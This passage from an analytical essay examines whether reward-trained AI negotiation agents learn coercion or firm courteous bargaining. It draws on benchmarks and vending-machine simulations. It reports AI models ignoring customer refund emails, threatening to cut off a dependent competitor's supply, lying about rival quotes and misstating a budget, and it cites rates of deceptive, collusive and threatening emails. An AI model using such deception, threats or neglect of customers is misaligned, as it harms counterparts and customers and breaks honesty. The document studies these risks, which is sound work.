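For the bicycle, with limits of $500 and $400, a price of $450 would score 0.5 and a price of $410 would score 0.9. A failed negotiation scored zero, and the model got −1 if it offered more than its budget. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, used almost the same reward for models haggling over groceries. These rewards count failed deals correctly, but they leave out the effect of one negotiation on later ones, and the models had no memory of earlier negotiations. An agent trained this way would maximise the third column of the table, when its owner needs it to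 maximise the fourth.

#### Ranking the attempts

Replacing rewards with ranks can also favour pressure. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had the model attempt each scenario 16 times, then replaced the rewards with their ranks, from worst to best. This prevents one unusual result from destabilising the training, but it also discards the size of each gain and loss.

This example compares two attempts by the buyer with a good alternative, one with the tactic and one without, and assumes that every sale made with the tactic is worth more than every ordinary sale. The tactic then ranks higher whenever it ends in a deal, which is 58% of the time. Ordinary bargaining ranks higher only when it succeeds and the tactic fails, which is 31% of the time, and both fail in the remaining cases. The training would therefore reinforce the tactic even though it loses $3.66 on average. The tactic ranks higher more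 often than ordinary bargaining until fewer than 43% of its attempts end in a deal, but it stops paying at 65%. Real prices vary more than this example allows, which would weaken the effect, and the experiment doesn't show how much ranking influenced what the models learned.

#### Costs that nobody charges to the agent

An agent may also neglect consequences that its score leaves out. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench Arena in which language models manage competing vending-machine businesses for a year. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs. In one run it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty. A real firm would have faced bad reviews and perhaps a regulator. OpenAI's GPT-5.6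 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won, so a high profit did not require ignoring customers, even in a simulation with little penalty for doing so.

### Counterparts that are too weak or too touchy

The reward also depends on who plays the other side in training. Miceli-Barone and colleagues first tested five models without extra training, and they reached a deal in at least 97% of their negotiations. When the researchers then trained a smaller model as the seller, one version pushed the average price above the most the buyer was supposed to pay, so the buyer model lost money. Most people would walk away from such an offer, so the seller's reward came partly from a weakness that most human customers would not share.

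Counterparts who refuse too readily cause the opposite error. If a simulated buyer leaves as often as one with a good alternative, but the real customers have no alternative, the developer will measure a loss of $3.66 where the firm would gain $4.62. Experiments with people who have only a few cents at stake could produce this error, as could a simulated customer told to take offence easily. Training against such counterparts would teach an agent to be softer than is best for its owner.

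Simulated people are therefore useful only if they respond to pressure roughly as real people do, and there is reason to doubt that they do. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025) compared language models with people in disputes, found that the models behaved differently, and warns that models can simplify or misrepresent how people act. Qian and colleagues found that their models matched people's total gains but bargained in a different way, and they warn that comparing outcomes alone can mislead. A developer who compared only outcomes could mistake the models for good stand-ins for people and train a coercive agent on opponents who give in much more easily than people do.

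People may also treat a machine differently from the start. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,552 people played the ultimatum game, the prisoner's dilemma and other economic games. They showed less trust, cooperation and fairness when they knew the opponent was a language model. If this makes customers quicker to leave, the ordinary share of deals would be lower, and a tactic that pays when that share is 95% loses money when it is 75%. The games did not measure how often people walk away from a sale, so this is a guess.

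The problem is smaller when the real counterpart is also an AI. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) argues that training a sales agent on simulated customers is not a limitation if AI agents will do the buying, since the agent will then face much the same customers in use as in training. But a firm would still need to know whose models it will face, because models differ so much in how readily they concede.

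Vaccaro and Curhan suggest running large numbers of negotiations between models, adding smaller samples of people, and using the human data to correct the results. For a threat, this would mean measuring p(T) and p(0) with people who can leave, even if models supply most of the training.

### Tests that score more than the deal

Several benchmarks now measure the chance of a deal separately from its value. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 agents in the same 1,800 negotiations with a scripted counterpart whose limit, urgency and attitude the evaluators knew. Each agent's score is the share of the available gain it wins over all negotiations in which a deal was possible. This equals the share of those negotiations that end in a deal multiplied by the average gain per deal, which is the first part of the payoff test.

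The test also measures how often an agent signs a deal when it should have walked away, how well it judges the other side, and how often it breaks the rules. The leading models almost always closed a deal when one was possible, but their gains varied widely. One of the six types of counterpart plays hardball, so the test can show whether an agent gives way to pressure. None of the main measures covers what the counterpart would do after signing.

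Longer simulations do better on this point. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) has groups of language models negotiate repeatedly, and measures trust as well as agreement and gains. In many of the conditions the models agreed less than half the time, so an agent that drives others away could end up worse off. Vending-Bench Arena scores a whole year's profit, and Li and colleagues found signs of retaliation in it. The odds that a model sent a deceptive, collusive, manipulative or threatening email were 1.65 times as high if the recipient had recently sent it one. They did not measure what such replies cost.

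Vaccaro and Curhan propose scoring an AI negotiator on the value it claims, the value both sides create, and how the counterpart feels afterwards, with weights that depend on the question. The counterpart's feelings could stand in for the later terms of the payoff test, which are hard to observe. But the developer has to choose how much weight to give those feelings, and if it is too little, the tactic would still look profitable. In the repeated case above, the reward would have to subtract more than $1.85 for damage to the relationship before the agent learned to avoid the tactic. Vaccaro and Curhan also ask whether dominance produces early gains that erode as counterparts grow resentful. Nobody has yet tested this with AI agents whose manner the researchers control.

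### Coercion or courteous firmness

#### The case that an agent would learn to coerce

In the calculation above, pressure raised the agent's payoff against one-off counterparts with no good alternative, and many training set-ups consist of such encounters. The agent also loses nothing by bluffing in them, since nobody remembers an empty threat. It can learn this without any ill will.

In *EvoEmo* (2025), selling agents selected over successive generations for the payoff they earned came to use psychological pressure and mild deception, such as inventing another interested buyer. Honest bargaining could also do well, but the search found the manipulative strategies more easily. An optimiser may therefore learn to coerce even where courtesy would earn as much. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), models told to be competitive or cunning won more often than others in a buying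 and selling game.

The clearest example of an explicit threat comes from a contest whose instructions said that only the most profitable agents would continue operating. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on the company's tests, reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off its supply to dictate its prices. The model created a counterpart with no good alternative rather than having to find one. If agents can do this, the first row of the table will apply more often than a developer would expect from looking at the market.

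*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that a later Claude model planned the same manoeuvre and lied to a supplier about a cheaper rival quote. The earlier Claude Opus 4.8 had largely stopped using such tactics. These are anecdotes from simulations, and the models were instructed to make money, not trained on the business's profits. The differences between versions also suggest that the rest of a model's training can suppress coercion.

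#### The case that it would learn firm but courteous bargaining

An agent that opens with a high demand already gets most of the available gain, so adding a threat pays only if it brings in more than it costs. Suppose the seller opens high against a buyer with no good alternative, adds a threat, and spends $20 punishing each refusal. The punishments cost her about $2 per negotiation, so she has to make another $2.25 on every sale to break even, assuming the threat drives no more buyers away. If the threat also brings the $5 legal cost, she has to make nearly $8 more per sale in total.

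The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained is the best evidence for this view. Its opening offers fell quickly at first, but then sellers stopped agreeing and its reward levelled off. It then offered slightly more. Later it lowered its openings again but kept about 90% of its deals by negotiating for longer and arguing more persuasively. In one test it had $56 to spend on a beauty product, opened at $10, and got it for $30. So the training taught it to make extreme demands and then concede, with no threat of harm.

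On new products, the trained buyer closed 92% of its possible deals and averaged a reward of 0.77, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a much stronger model in general, averaged 0.40. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer closed 75% of deals and GPT-5.4 as the buyer closed 91%, but the trained buyer earned more than twice the reward (0.41 versus 0.18). A firm that used the trained buyer would gain on each purchase but have about 16 more failed talks in every hundred. The reward doesn't measure how those 16 suppliers would respond in later negotiations.

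The researchers also tested the trained buyer against hostile sellers. Its reward fell from 0.77 to 0.50 against a seller that insulted and threatened it, and to 0.12 against one that refused nearly every offer. Stubbornness therefore hurt the buyer more than abuse did, but part of each drop may come from failed deals, which also hurt the seller.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also found that training changed their models' offers more than their language. The trained models exchanged pleasantries much like those of the untrained model, but their prices moved beyond what the other side could afford. The training also lightly penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour, which may have helped keep its language polite.

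Li and colleagues studied vending simulations in which 13 models managed businesses with no instruction to behave well or badly. A classifier labelled 12.6% of 2,583 emails between the models as misaligned, meaning deceptive, collusive, manipulative or threatening. About 65% of those contained false claims and 21% proposed collusion. That leaves about 14% for threats and manipulation together, less than 2% of all emails. The classifier missed over 40% of the misaligned emails in a small check against a researcher's labels, so the true figure may be higher, but threats were not the models' main way of making money.

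#### What would decide between them

An agent trained on prices against other models seems more likely to become courteous and firm than threatening, but it may still be dishonest. Liu's trained buyer said it could pay at most $30 when it had $56. The sellers trained by Miceli-Barone and colleagues fell by up to 0.72 points on a five-step honesty scale, and the harm to the buyers came from the prices. When both sides used the trained model, they closed fewer deals and together lost up to 14% of the value available. An agent can therefore hurt its counterparts, and eventually its owner, without sending a threat that a filter for abusive language would catch.

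The forecast also depends on what the training counterparts respond to. An optimiser gains little from threats if it trains against models like those in *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*, which hardly responded to urgent wording. But many people yield to threats, so a developer who replaced the simulated customers with real people, and still scored each negotiation separately, might see the agent start making threats that the earlier training never rewarded.
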